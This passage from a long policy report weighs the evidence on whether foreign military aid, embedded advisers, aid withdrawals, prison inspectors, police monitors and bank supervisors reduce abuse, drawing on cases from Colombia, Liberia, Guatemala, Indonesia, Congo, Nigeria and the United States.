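Washington might have sent more aid because violence near the bases was already rising. To account for this, Dube and Naidu used changes in American military aid to countries outside Latin America. That aid rose sharply after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for reasons unrelated to Colombian villages, and aid to Colombia tended to rise and fall with it. When they considered only the changes in aid to Colombia that followed this worldwide pattern, the estimated effect on paramilitary attacks roughly doubled.

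They also tested possible reasons for the increase. If the aid had helped the army drive out the guerrillas and the paramilitaries had moved into the gap, guerrilla attacks near the bases should have fallen, but there was no clear change. If the paramilitaries had followed army offensives, controlling for the number of government attacks should have removed most of the effect, but the effect barely changed. The remaining explanation is that soldiers shared weapons, transport and intelligence with the paramilitaries, which human rights groups and former paramilitaries had described in detail. In election years, more aid was also associated with more killings by paramilitaries near the bases, but not with more killings by guerrillas.

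Dube and Naidu did not know how much aid each base received, so they assumed that a base's presence was a good enough guide. Their evidence on timing also comes from only 18 years of national aid figures. When they allowed violence near bases to follow its own trend and to shift after 2001, the estimate based on worldwide aid stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant. Comparing places with and without bases also cannot rule out that some of the extra attacks near bases moved there from elsewhere.

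The findings still cast serious doubt on the expectation that aid stays with the units that receive it. Dube and Naidu report that the Colombian armed forces largely evaded American vetting, for instance by moving soldiers accused of abuses between brigades. They also found that increases in aid had no clear effect on coca growing near the bases, and that anti-drug operations there fell.

### What Liberian soldiers learned

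In April 1979 thousands of people in Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, protested against a planned rise in the price of rice. President William Tolbert ordered soldiers to fire into the crowd, and more than 40 people died. The US had been training the Liberian army for 18 years. It had taught soldiers both to respect human rights and to obey civilian leaders, but they could not do both when Tolbert ordered them to shoot.

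In *Soldiers' Dilemma*, Joyce (2022) surveyed Liberian soldiers to examine how soldiers respond to such a conflict. Liberia was a good place to look for successful teaching because the US rebuilt the country's army from scratch after the civil war ended in 2003 and heavily emphasized human rights and civilian control. Joyce gave some soldiers a scenario in which a political leader orders the army to put down protests by force, then compared their answers with those of soldiers who had not heard the scenario.

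Among soldiers who had not heard the scenario, those with more American training gave more support to human rights and civilian control. The training seems to have had some influence, or at least the soldiers knew what their teachers wanted to hear. Soldiers who heard the scenario were less willing to choose between the two principles and more concerned with keeping the army united. The shift was strongest among those with the most American training, who became less willing to put human rights first and less supportive of democratic principles.

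The Modern War Institute's *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Joyce's summary for a military audience, reports that American officials largely ignore the conflict and, when they do consider it, expect soldiers to put human rights first. Her results suggest that soldiers may instead do whatever they think is best for the army, which could mean shooting protesters, disobeying the president or even overthrowing him.

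Joyce chose at random which soldiers heard the scenario, so the scenario probably caused the change in their answers. But American training was not assigned at random, and soldiers with more of it may have served longer or been more attached to the army to begin with. Either could explain why they cared more about unity. The Heights' *Joyce Examines U.S. Military Training's Impact on International Human Rights* quotes her as saying that the training "made soldiers less willing to prioritize human rights", which is a stronger claim than the design can support. The survey also measured what soldiers told a researcher, and they might act differently in front of a real crowd.

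Even so, her study gives a plausible reason why good classroom results may not carry over into a crisis. Lee and colleagues criticise the Pentagon's human rights courses as too academic and legalistic, and recommend helping armies make practical plans for protecting civilians. With a plan, a captain might at least know what to do about an order to fire on a crowd before he receives one, though the plan would not protect him from a president who wants the order carried out.

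### A long mission in the southern Philippines

In 2002 American special forces began advising the Philippine army in its fight against Abu Sayyaf, an Islamist group known for kidnappings and bombings. About 1,300 Americans took part in the first deployment, which centred on the island of Basilan. Roughly 500 or 600 were there at any time for most of the next decade, until the US wound the mission down in 2014. They lived on Philippine bases, trained soldiers, supplied intelligence, and helped plan operations and run clinics for villagers. Philippine law and the mission's own rules kept them out of combat except in self-defence.

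The American mission in the Philippines was much closer to embedded oversight than a course in Kansas is. There was about one American for every 200 members of the Philippine armed forces, and the ratio was far higher in the few provinces where the Americans worked. In El Salvador, the official limit allowed about one adviser for every 1,000 soldiers. The Philippine mission also lasted long enough for some Americans to return for several tours and get to know the same officers.

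A 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, judged the mission largely successful. It reported that insurgent attacks in the area fell by more than half between 2000 and 2012, and that Abu Sayyaf lost about two-thirds of its fighters. Civilians probably benefited from the reduced fighting, but these figures don't show whether the army treated them any better. A ceasefire with the region's largest rebel group may also have reduced the violence.

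The army often behaved terribly outside the mission area. Gunmen killed hundreds of left-wing activists across the Philippines in the early and mid-2000s. Philip Alston, the UN's investigator of extrajudicial killings, visited in 2007 and held the army responsible for many of the deaths, which he linked to its campaign against communist rebels. The killings fell after he and others publicised them and the US Congress attached conditions to a small part of its military aid to the Philippines. American advisers in the south were poorly placed to stop the killings because they worked with different units against a different enemy.

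Abuses also happened close to the advisers. In February 2008 Philippine troops raided a village in Maimbung, on the island of Jolo, and killed eight people, including children. A survivor said she had seen American soldiers on a navy boat nearby, but the US embassy denied that Americans had taken part. The raid is a reason to doubt that having advisers in the same province was enough to prevent abuse, though it does not show that they made the army worse.

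Without a comparison between similar Philippine units with and without resident Americans, the mission mainly shows that a small group of advisers can stay for more than a decade and help an army weaken an insurgency.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

These studies disagree less than they appear to, because the outsiders supplied different things and the researchers counted different kinds of harm.

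| Evidence | What outsiders supplied | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omelicheva and colleagues | Courses, aid and sales | Deliberate killings of civilians | Fewer with more IMET students, more with total aid |
| Sullivan and colleagues | Weapons and military aid of any kind | Repression by the state | Worse |
| Dube and Naidu | Money and equipment for brigades | Attacks by paramilitaries | More near bases |
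| Joyce | Training for a rebuilt army | Soldiers' stated attitudes | Better in general, worse when principles conflict |
| Philippines mission | Resident advisers and intelligence | Strength of the insurgents | Insurgents weaker, effect on abuse unclear |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government sends 50 officers to American colleges and also imports armoured vehicles. The courses prevent 5 killings a year and the vehicles enable 15 more. A study of the courses and a study of the vehicles would reach opposite conclusions about whether engagement helps, and both would be right. The government's critics would also be right that the courses and vehicles together led to 10 more deaths a year.

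The findings also depend on which perpetrators and victims a study counts. An army that hands its killings to paramilitaries may improve its own record while civilians are no safer, and an index of state repression could miss much of that shift. None of the statistical studies counts accidental deaths from air strikes, which American advice in Yemen mainly aimed to reduce.

On balance, the evidence that weapons and money do harm is stronger than the evidence that training helps. Two studies using different methods found harm from material support, and the Colombian one also traced a likely route from the aid to the killings. The evidence for training depends heavily on one study, which has an implausibly large effect and a result that disappears on a broader measure of abuse. These findings support the case for no longer supplying an abusive army, but they provide little evidence on whether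 to also withdraw advisers who provide only advice and scrutiny.

None of the studies isolates the effect of embedded oversight. IMET students mostly leave their armies to study in the US, so the program doesn't require an outsider inside the foreign army. The measure of aid after civil wars combines advisers, rifles and cash. The Colombian study tracks where money went but does not measure whether Americans were there to watch how soldiers used it.

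### A study that could isolate oversight

A better study would start with units that all receive the same equipment and courses, then choose by lottery which ones also get resident outsiders. Governments often have too few advisers for every unit, so a lottery need not deprive anyone of help they would otherwise have received. The researchers could also divide the outsiders into groups, with some giving confidential advice, some reporting abuses to an authority outside the army, and some both reporting abuses and able to suspend a unit's supplies. Comparing these groups would show how much advice, detection and leverage each contribute.

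The researchers would again need counts of abuse that do not depend on the outsiders. They would also have to count abuses by paramilitaries and neighbouring units, and keep counting for several years after the outsiders left.

Such a study would need many units. Suppose brigades commit an average of 10 abuses a year, with a standard deviation of 8 between brigades, and resident monitors reduce the average to 7. Researchers would need about 110 brigades with monitors and 110 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in one year's data, which is more brigades than most armies have. They could manage with fewer by using smaller units, combining several countries, or sending monitors to brigades in random order and comparing each brigade's record before and after they arrive.

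## What armies did after outsiders cut ties

Nobody has assigned withdrawals at random either, so the evidence about leaving comes from individual armies. The United States or the United Nations cut support to the armies of Guatemala, Indonesia, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Nigeria, at least partly because of abuses. What followed ranged from genocide in Guatemala to Indonesia backing down within days.

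How an army responds depends largely on whether it can find another supplier. In the earlier formula, a threat to cut aid works when p × A > C. Once the outsiders have gone, the rulers weigh what they would gain by getting the aid back against what they would lose by reforming, and A must be reduced by the net value of anything they can buy elsewhere. Suppose American aid is worth 100 to them, and a second supplier offers weapons worth 80 but charges 10 more than the Americans did. Losing the Americans then leaves the rulers only 30 worse off. If prosecuting murderous officers would leave them 40 worse off, they will keep the officers and change suppliers.

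### Guatemala

In early 1977 the US government sent Congress human rights reports on nearly 80 countries that received American military help. Guatemala responded by refusing in advance any military aid that depended on a foreign government's judgement of its internal affairs, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Guatemala to the Department of State*. Congress halted military sales later that year, so both sides contributed to the break. The break was incomplete, since weapons already on order kept arriving and the CIA kept working with Guatemalan military intelligence, according to Doyle's *The United States and Guatemala*, a history based on declassified American documents.

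The embassy thought the refusal would hurt the army considerably, because the army had planned to buy American helicopters and needed spare parts for its existing equipment. But the US had already ended equipment grants and delayed some sales over Guatemala's dispute with Belize, so the army had less to lose. The army also kept its US-trained officers and an intelligence service that the CIA had helped to build.

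Israel replaced much of the rest. Guatemala had signed its first military agreement with Israel in 1974, according to The Wire's *Israel's Attorney General Declines Criminal Probe Into Israeli Role in Guatemala Atrocities*. Eitay Mack, who wrote the article, is a lawyer behind the complaint that sought the probe. Citing Israeli and American cables, he writes that Israel supplied transport aircraft, armoured vehicles and rifles for every army unit, and helped set up an ammunition factory in Guatemala in 1980. Israel had commercial reasons to sell, since weapons made up about a tenth of its exports, according to MERIP's *Israel and Guatemala* (1986). Taiwan also sold arms to Guatemala.

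Washington did little to stop this. In June 1977, three months after the break, it gave emergency permission for a plane carrying 4,000 Israeli rifles to land in New York on its way to Guatemala. Doyle notes that President Carter did not press America's allies to stay out, although he could have.

The killing then became far worse. A truth commission set up under the 1996 peace agreement found that 91% of the violations it documented took place between 1978 and 1984, and that the state was responsible for 93% of all violations, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Truth or Reconciliation Mechanism*. The commission verified 626 massacres and concluded that the state committed genocide against groups of Maya people between 1981 and 1983. One group, the Ixil, lost 70% to 90% of its villages, the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported.

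Meanwhile, American officials twice offered help in return for restraint. In 1980 a general sent by President Carter made the offer to President Romeo Lucas García, who said he was sorry but could not do what they asked. Lucas García also turned down President Reagan's envoy the following year.

The break did not prevent the massacres or deprive the army of the means to carry them out, but it probably did not cause them. By American estimates, the guerrillas had grown to about 4,000 fighters, and the army had seen a government like its own overthrown in Nicaragua in 1979. In El Salvador, where the US interrupted military aid only briefly, the killing also peaked in the early 1980s.

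The US could still see what was happening in Guatemala after the break. In February 1982 the CIA reported that the army would probably destroy a number of villages. But the embassy worked for an administration that wanted to resume aid and needed Guatemala to look better. That November, the State Department's human rights bureau complained that the embassy had not attributed any rural killings to the army in its cables. In this case, officials' hope of restoring the relationship distorted reporting more than the break did.

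Isolation may eventually have had some effect. Once the army had nearly destroyed the guerrillas, its leaders decided to hand power to a civilian president, partly to attract foreign aid. But while the rural massacres wound down in 1983, more than 100 people a month disappeared in the capital, twice the rate under Lucas García. The US Congress approved up to $5 million in non-lethal equipment for Guatemala in 1985, after the country had secretly helped the US arm rebels in Nicaragua.

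The US cut military aid again in December 1990, after soldiers murdered Michael DeVine, an American innkeeper, and the high command covered it up. A court convicted an army captain in 1993, but other officers helped him flee the country. The CIA kept funding military intelligence until 1995. Even before the cut, the army had responded to American pressure by restricting visits to its bases, because it thought the visitors were looking for evidence of abuse.

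### Indonesia

In November 1991 Indonesian soldiers fired on a crowd in Dili, the capital of East Timor, which Indonesia had invaded in 1975. The army said 19 people died, an Indonesian commission said at least 50, and VOA later reported more than 250. In response, Congress stopped paying for Indonesian officers to attend American military schools in 1992. The Clinton administration later blocked a sale of fighter jets and banned sales of crowd-control equipment.

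According to *Indonesia*, a report for Congress (Niksch 1998), the training money came to just over $2 million a year, and the executive branch helped the army get round the ban. It let Indonesia pay for the courses itself, and American troops trained Indonesia's special forces, Kopassus, under a separate programme. It also reportedly encouraged Australia to train more Indonesian soldiers. Indonesia moved its arms purchases to Britain, Australia and Western Europe. Congress restored some of the training money in 1996, but a year later President Suharto withdrew from the programme that money funded and cancelled an order for nine American fighter jets, blaming criticism in Congress.

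Indonesia made its main concessions over Dili before Congress cut the training. Suharto replaced two senior commanders and ordered trials in which eight members of the military received sentences of 8 to 18 months. Thirteen civilians involved in the demonstration received sentences of six years to life. Abuses continued through the 1990s, and in 1998 the army admitted that members of Kopassus had kidnapped political dissidents. American officials said their appeals that April had led to the release of some of the missing. Because so much training continued, we can learn little from these years about what a real withdrawal would have done.

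Cutting ties was tested more seriously in 1999. On 30 August, East Timor voted for independence in a UN-run referendum. The Indonesian army and the militias it backed killed more than 1,000 people that year and drove most of the population from their homes. On 9 September, President Clinton suspended all military ties, and he soon stopped arms sales too. This time the European Union also imposed a four-month arms embargo, cutting off some of the suppliers Indonesia had used after 1991.

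Although the army could manage without American courses, the government could not easily do without foreign loans. Indonesia's economy had shrunk by about 13% in 1998, and it depended on a rescue led by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF and the World Bank, which no other lender could have replaced, held back lending as the violence continued. On 12 September, Suharto's successor, B. J. Habibie, agreed to admit an international force. The first troops landed eight days later under Australian command, and the violence subsided as Indonesian forces left.

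The suspension of military ties probably explains little of this, because the US was supplying so little by then. The threat to Indonesia's finances was much larger. Habibie had also offered the referendum himself, and the army had lost standing since Suharto's fall. A foreign force was ready to go in, so East Timorese civilians did not have to wait for the Indonesian army to reform.

The Indonesian army did not reform quickly elsewhere. In 2005 the campaign group ETAN quoted a State Department report that security forces had murdered, tortured and raped people, especially in Aceh province. By then, courts had cleared the last four Indonesian officials accused of atrocities in East Timor, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Debate reignites over US aid to Indonesia*. The army did give up its reserved seats in parliament in 2004, but Indonesians had been demanding that since Suharto's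 fall, and it is impossible to separate the suspension's effect from the effect of their demands.

The US began restoring military ties with Indonesia within a year of suspending them in 1999. It invited Indonesian officers to observe an exercise in Thailand, saying it wanted to encourage reform, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. and Indonesia Resume Military Ties*. It hardened its position again after gunmen killed two American teachers in Papua in 2002, then resumed full training in February 2005. That November it lifted the arms embargo, citing counterterrorism and maritime security as well as reform, Democracy Now!'s *US Resumes Ties with Indonesian Military* (2005) reported. By then, Indonesia's courts had still not punished the officers responsible for the violence of 1999.

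Defense Secretary Robert Gates did not announce a gradual return to working with Kopassus until July 2010, after Indonesian officials had hinted that they might turn to China instead. In 2013 Kopassus soldiers raided a prison near Yogyakarta and shot four detainees dead. A military court convicted them and sentenced the ringleader to 11 years, far more than any member of the military had received for the Dili killings. That is some sign of change, although the killings were in Java, where the national press was watching. Prabowo Subianto, a former Kopassus commander whom the army dismissed over the 1998 kidnappings, became president of Indonesia in 2024.

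### The UN and the Congolese army

UN peacekeepers in Congo were supposed to protect civilians, but they also helped an army that attacked civilians. In 2009 they supported an offensive against rebels in the east with transport, intelligence, fire support and daily allowances for 16,000 soldiers (Hirschmann 2020, *Cooperating with evil?*). Human Rights Watch (2009) reported that UN officials spent months discussing the army's abuses privately with the government. In November they suspended support to the units they believed had killed at least 62 civilians around Lukweti.

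No other supplier offered comparable help across eastern Congo, but the UN suspended support only for some units and kept supporting the rest of the army. UN officials told the journalist Joe Bavier that they had to stay involved to prevent further abuses. The government objected to the suspension and promised to remove soldiers proved guilty, according to *MONUC Re-affirms Decision to Suspend Logistical Support* (Clottey, 2009).

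The UN was also protecting its own reputation. The army had just made Bosco Ntaganda a general, though he was a rebel leader wanted by the International Criminal Court for war crimes. Hirschmann argues that outside criticism of the UN for working with people like him threatened its legitimacy and pushed it to set formal conditions. According to Congo Research Group's *Pitfalls of supporting Congolese army* (2010), by 2010 the mission was refusing to transport some units with notorious commanders and had barred several commanders from boarding its planes.

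In 2011 the UN adopted the Human Rights Due Diligence Policy, which made these conditions a rule for all its dealings with outside security forces. UN bodies must refuse support when a force is highly likely to commit grave violations. If a force commits violations after support has begun, the UN body must raise them with the government, and must suspend or change the support if they are grave. At first the Congo mission looked mainly at a unit's record. It later began estimating future risk, and according to *Enabling Support by Mitigating Risk* (Levine-Spound, 2020), it now usually approves support with safeguards such as training or a local monitoring committee. As a result, the mission refuses support less often and relies on safeguards that it has great difficulty checking.

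In 2013, the threat of losing UN support led the army to act, but it held few people responsible. Soldiers had raped more than 100 women and girls around the town of Minova the previous November, and the UN told the government to act or lose support for two battalions. The army suspended 12 officers, and the UN continued its support. But when a military court tried 39 soldiers, it convicted only two of rape.

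Two years later the threat failed. The UN and the army were preparing a joint offensive against the Democratic Forces for the Liberation of Rwanda (FDLR), a rebel group, when President Joseph Kabila put Generals Bruno Mandevu and Fall Sikabwe in charge. Both were reportedly on a UN list of commanders linked to abuses. The UN asked Kabila to replace them, but he refused and denounced the request as an intrusion on Congo's sovereignty, according to The Citizen's *Can the United Nations patch things up in Congo*. The UN withdrew its support for the offensive and the army went ahead alone.

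Kabila may have found the demand easy to resist because the UN had not published its allegations against Mandevu. Vogel reports in *After UN-Kinshasa fallout, operations against FDLR begin in eastern DRC* that the UN had also recently worked with Sikabwe in another province under a waiver. Relations were already bad. The UN had just documented the killing of at least 20 civilians during protests against Kabila's government, according to a 2015 report to the UN Security Council, and the government had expelled the UN's human rights chief in Congo a few months earlier. Without UN help, the army pushed the rebels out of some positions but did not reduce their military strength. The UN and the Congolese government agreed to resume joint operations in January 2016.

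It is unclear whether any of this reduced abuse. According to a UN statement republished by PeaceWomen, the mission screened more than 2,000 soldiers and police in a year and suspended support to two battalions. A senior general quoted in the statement gave an assurance that his troops respected the policy. But Levine-Spound found that Congolese forces were still regularly responsible for more than half of the human rights violations recorded in the country each month. A fair test would compare units that lost support with similar ones that kept it, but no such comparison is available.

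Congo shows that outsiders can stop supplying an army and still monitor it, roughly as Lewis proposed for Yemen. The UN's human rights staff stayed in the country and kept recording abuses during both suspensions. But they had their own Security Council mandate, which a team of military mentors would not normally have.

### Nigeria

In 2014, as the Islamist group Boko Haram was seizing towns across north-eastern Nigeria, the US refused to let Israel sell Nigeria American-made Cobra attack helicopters. It cited the Nigerian army's treatment of civilians and doubts about whether Nigeria could maintain the aircraft. In December, Lee and colleagues report, Nigeria cancelled American training for one of its battalions. Nigeria thus broke off part of the relationship itself, as Guatemala's government had done in 1977.

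Nigeria badly wanted helicopters but did not depend on American aid, which was a few million dollars a year, compared with a defence budget of about $2 billion. It bought attack helicopters from Russia and armed drones from China, and hired South African contractors to train a strike force and fight alongside it. With help from Chad and Niger, it recaptured most of the lost towns in 2015.

The Nigerian army's worst known abuses came before the break with the United States. Amnesty International reported in June 2015 that more than 7,000 men and boys had died in military detention since 2011. Military records it obtained showed more than 1,400 bodies arriving at a mortuary from Giwa barracks in June 2013 alone. Amnesty counted 149 deaths at the barracks in the first months of 2016, but American policy may have had nothing to do with the drop. Boko Haram had attacked the barracks in March 2014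 and freed many of the detainees, and soldiers then killed more than 640 of those they recaptured. Soldiers also killed nearly 350 members of a Shia group in the city of Zaria in December 2015, a year after the American training ended.

Nigeria also changed presidents in 2015. Muhammadu Buhari promised to investigate the army's abuses, and the US improved relations with Nigeria before he had prosecuted any senior officer for those abuses. It gave Nigeria 24 armoured vehicles in January 2016 and prepared to sell it 12 light attack aircraft. In January 2017 a Nigerian jet bombed a camp for displaced people at Rann, killing at least 90. The Obama administration suspended the sale in its last days, but the Trump administration approved it that August, for up to $593 million. In 2022 the US approved a sale of nearly $1 billion in attack helicopters descended from the Cobra.

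### Which conditions went with improvement

The table separates the main episodes, since what outsiders withdrew and how much it mattered changed over time.

| Episode | What outsiders withdrew | Army's or government's need | Other suppliers | Abuse afterwards | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala, 1977 | Arms sales and training, incompletely | Moderate | Israel, Taiwan | Far worse | Guerrillas grew, revolution in Nicaragua |
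| Indonesia, 1992 | Paid training, some arms | Low | Britain, Australia, Western Europe | Continued | Little until the crisis of 1997–98 |
| Indonesia, 1999 | Military ties, arms, international loans | High for loans | None for loans | Fell in East Timor, continued in Aceh | Suharto had fallen, peacekeepers arrived |
| Congo, 2009 | UN support to particular units | High | Rest of the army | Unclear | UN tightened its rules |
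| Congo, 2015 | UN support for one offensive | High | None comparable | Unclear | Political crisis over Kabila's rule |
| Nigeria, 2014 | Helicopters, then training | Low, except for helicopters | Russia, China, contractors | Fewer deaths at Giwa, new massacre at Zaria | New president, Boko Haram lost ground |

Indonesia in 1999 is the only case in which abuse clearly fell soon after outsiders cut ties and their pressure probably helped. The government stood to lose loans it could not get elsewhere, and some of its usual arms suppliers had joined the embargo. It also faced a specific demand, to admit peacekeepers, which President Habibie could meet without giving up power. These conditions were all present at once, so we cannot tell from this case which of them was essential.

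The other cases suggest that depending on outside help is not enough to make an army comply. Congo's army needed the UN's trucks and helicopters in 2015, but Kabila preferred a weaker offensive to letting foreigners choose his generals. In 2013 the army had suspended officers to keep the same kind of help, perhaps because the UN named a notorious crime and let the government decide whom to punish. Lucas García faced a much harder demand, since the US asked him to give up the methods he was using against a growing insurgency.

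There is little sign that withdrawal itself made these armies more abusive. The main caution for people who favour leaving is that an army can replace rifles and basic training quite easily, so withdrawal may not reduce its capacity to kill. A country that leaves does at least stop contributing, which is all DAWN's moral argument requires. But it is still contributing if it helps an ally deliver rifles to the army, as the US did in 1977.

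These four cases were chosen because they are well known, so they cannot show how often withdrawal works. They also leave out the threats that worked best. If an army quietly drops an abusive commander because it fears losing its aid, the outsiders stay and nobody records a withdrawal.

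## Whether monitors on site reduce abuse in prisons, police forces and banks

Outsiders who worked with armies usually brought weapons, money or training along with their scrutiny, so it is hard to tell what the scrutiny achieved by itself. Prison inspectors, police monitors and bank examiners may make an institution look more respectable than it deserves, but they don't supply it with such aid. Their record is therefore a better test of whether people behave less badly when an outsider is watching.

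### Torture in police stations and prisons

In *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), Richard Carver and Lisa Handley compared 16 countries, from Norway to Ethiopia, over the years 1985 to 2014. The Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT), a campaign group in Geneva, commissioned the study.

Carver and Handley first had to estimate how much torture took place in each country each year. They wrote in International Law Observer that other researchers' indices, based mostly on the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department, contained too many erroneous changes in the reported incidence of torture. They built their own score by checking the annual reports against other documents and interviews.

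Carver and Handley also scored dozens of preventive measures, in four groups. One group, detention safeguards, includes telling a suspect's family about the arrest and letting him see a lawyer and a doctor. The other three cover the investigation and prosecution of torturers, monitoring bodies that visit places of detention, and bodies that handle complaints. Within each group, they scored the law separately from what officials did. A country that promised every suspect a lawyer but kept lawyers out of its police stations would score well on law and badly on practice.

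Detention practice had the strongest link with lower torture, followed by prosecution and then monitoring, while complaints bodies made no measurable difference. According to APT's summary of the findings, *Does torture prevention work?*, the most effective safeguards apply from the first moments of detention. This timing may explain much of the ranking, because police have most reason to torture a suspect in the first hours or days, when they want a confession. A lawyer may arrive that evening, but an inspector may not come for months. The lawyer is also an outsider with a right to enter the building, so the ranking doesn't really count against outside scrutiny.

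The study is much less useful for judging how much monitoring reduces torture. APT reports that torture fell in all 16 countries and probably elsewhere too. If a country adds safeguards during the same 30 years in which torture is falling for other reasons, such as the end of a dictatorship, the two will be correlated even if the safeguards do nothing. Carver and Handley also scored both torture and safeguards, and a researcher who knows that torture has fallen may rate the inspectors more favorably.

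In *Factor interaction in prevention of torture*, the physician Hans Draminsky Petersen objects to ranking the measures at all, because he thinks they work together. For example, a doctor's record of bruises helps a prosecutor, and guards take inspectors more seriously when a prosecutor is willing to act. Petersen also notes that Carver and Handley left out ill-treatment short of torture, although APT cites their work as evidence about both torture and lesser ill-treatment.

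Few of the monitors in the study had the strongest powers. A UN treaty adopted in 2002 requires its members to set up inspectorates that can visit any place of detention and interview prisoners in private. APT says only two of the 16 countries had a working inspectorate of this kind, and only for part of the period. Most prison monitors also visit prisons rather than being based in them, so the study is only partly relevant to embedded oversight.

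Georgia, one of the countries in the study, shows how little inspectors may achieve on their own. In 2009 it made its ombudsman the inspector required by the treaty. His office reported ill-treatment at Gldani prison in Tbilisi, but the authorities did little about it. In September 2012 television channels broadcast videos of guards there beating and sexually assaulting prisoners. The minister in charge of prisons resigned, the president gave the ombudsman her job, and the governing party lost an election two weeks later.

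### Police departments under court order

American police monitors often have a judge's backing. In 1994, after Los Angeles police officers beat the motorist Rodney King, Congress let the Justice Department investigate and sue police departments over practices such as excessive force, according to Law360's *Trump DOJ's Shift Threatens To Upend Police Reform*. By 2017 the Justice Department had investigated 69 agencies and settled with 40. Half of the settlements were consent decrees, which a federal court can enforce, and the rest had no enforcement mechanism.

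A consent decree typically requires changes to training, discipline and how officers record their use of force. The court often appoints a team of monitors, usually including lawyers and former police chiefs. They read officers' reports, question staff and tell the judge whether the city is complying. If the city refuses, the judge can hold it in contempt. The process can cost millions of dollars, and it is slow. The Los Angeles decree, for example, ran from 2001 to 2013.

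The criminologist Li Sian Goh (2020) estimated how federal action affected the number of people killed by police. She compared more than 900 departments between 2000 and 2016, 36 of which had been subject to some kind of federal intervention. Official counts miss about half of these deaths, so she used Fatal Encounters, an independent database that draws on press reports, public records and volunteers' contributions and does not depend on the monitors.

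| Federal action | Can a court enforce it? | Outsiders checking compliance | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | No | Investigators, for about a year | Fell 27% |
| Consent decree with monitors | Yes | Yes | Fell 29% |
| Consent decree without monitors | Yes | No court-appointed team | No significant change |
| Letter recommending reforms | No | No | Rose 85% |

If the estimates are right, a court order does little unless someone checks whether the police obey it. Goh suggests departments may have seen the letters as a mild rebuke and carried on as before, which would explain why deaths did not fall but not why they nearly doubled.

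With only 36 departments spread across these categories, a few cities could have produced any of the results. The study found no significant change under unmonitored decrees, but the estimate may have been too imprecise to detect one, so this does not show that they worked less well than monitored decrees. The Justice Department usually investigates after a notorious incident, when deaths are likely to fall back anyway. Goh has also written, more cautiously, that there is little evidence that decrees aimed at the use of force reduce killings by police.

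### When officers respond by doing less

A police department can also reduce its abuses by doing less policing. *Policing the Police* (Devi and Fryer, 2020) measures how crime changed after federal and state investigations of police departments. Homicides and total crime fell on average after investigations that were not preceded by a viral incident of police using deadly force, but rose sharply after those that were. Devi and Fryer estimate that the investigations following viral incidents caused almost 900 extra homicides and almost 34,000 extra felonies. For comparison, American police shoot and kill roughly 1,000 people a year nationwide.

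Devi and Fryer's leading explanation is that officers abruptly stopped doing much of their work. In Chicago, encounters between police and civilians fell by almost 90% in the month after officials announced the investigation. Encounters fell by 54% in Riverside, California, and in St. Louis, activities that officers initiated themselves fell by 46%. Devi and Fryer also tested whether residents' loss of trust in the police or stricter consent decrees were to blame, but neither explanation fitted the data.

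The worrying result rests on only five investigations, which began amid protests and intense anger at the police. Officers might have pulled back, and violence might have risen, even without federal involvement. In Chicago, officers also had to fill in a much longer form for each street stop from January 2016, a few weeks after the investigation began, under an agreement with the American Civil Liberties Union. The longer form probably caused some of the fall in stops.

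Devi and Fryer's estimates also concern the start of an investigation, not the years of monitoring that may follow. They still show that counting only an institution's own abuses can miss other harm. If officers stopped getting out of their cars, police would kill fewer people, and Goh's measure would improve even if residents were killing each other more often. But crime fell after the quieter investigations, so outside scrutiny does not always make a city more dangerous.

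### The Justice Department's retreat in 2025

Federal enforcement has swung with each change of administration. Under George W. Bush, the Justice Department preferred letters to new settlements. In November 2018, on his last day as attorney general, Jeff Sessions circulated a memo restricting consent decrees, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Merrick Garland lifted the restrictions in 2021, according to The Bulwark's *Consent Decrees for Police Reform*.

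In May 2025 the department went further and moved to drop its cases against Minneapolis and Louisville, where police had killed George Floyd and Breonna Taylor in 2020. The Biden administration had negotiated consent decrees with both cities in its last weeks, but no judge had approved them. The department also closed investigations of police in six other places, including Phoenix and Memphis, and retracted its findings of unconstitutional conduct there. It said such decrees took control of policing away from local communities.

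The retreat is a poor test of what happens when monitors leave, because no federal monitors had started work in Minneapolis or Louisville. Minneapolis also still had a monitor under a separate court-enforced agreement with the state of Minnesota. Louisville said it would hire its own monitor, but a city can more easily ignore a monitor who does not report to a judge.

Even a clean withdrawal would take a long time to evaluate. Suppose police in a typical city kill four people a year without monitors, and monitoring reduces this by 29%, as Goh estimates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 40 years of data with monitors and 40 without. Twenty cities could supply that with two years of data from before the change and two from after, but one or two cities could not supply enough in 2025 and 2026.

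Decrees that judges have approved are harder for a new administration to abandon, because the court has to agree to end them. This solves part of the problem that made American threats to Egypt so weak. A police chief under a decree cannot simply wait for an attorney general who dislikes enforcing decrees, although a chief who is only under investigation may be able to.

### How an office move removed bank supervisors

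The strongest evidence that monitoring affects conduct comes from American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mostly lent them out as home mortgages. In the early 1980s, new laws let them put much more money into commercial property and land development, riskier businesses that few of their managers understood. The government insured their deposits, so customers had little reason to worry about how the associations invested their money.

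Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised these associations. Federal examiners in the regional offices checked the accounts for rule violations but could not demand corrections. The regional banks' own supervisors visited the associations, judged whether their loans were sound and pressed their boards to fix problems.

In September 1983 the regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) report in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* that 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division quit because the move was hasty and the relocation packages were meagre. Only two of those who remained worked in the field. Together they were responsible for almost 500 associations across 550,000 square miles, whereas later in the decade supervisors normally handled no more than three associations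 each.

Examinations in the district fell by 28%, and many of the remaining ones lasted only part of a day. Normal supervision did not return for about two years. In early 1986, federal officials sent 250 supervisors and examiners from other regions to inspect the district's associations for six weeks.

The move makes a good experiment because officials wanted better transport links, which had nothing to do with how the associations were behaving. Texas had been asking for the office since the 1950s, and Arkansas lost the influence to keep it after a powerful senator died. The rules also stayed the same for the roughly 170 federally chartered associations that Kandrac and Schlusche studied.

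Before the move, risky property investments had followed similar trends in the district and elsewhere. Afterwards, the share of assets that the district's associations put into them rose by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than elsewhere, on average. By the end of 1985 the gap had passed 7 points, nearly as much as the district's starting share of about 7.5%.

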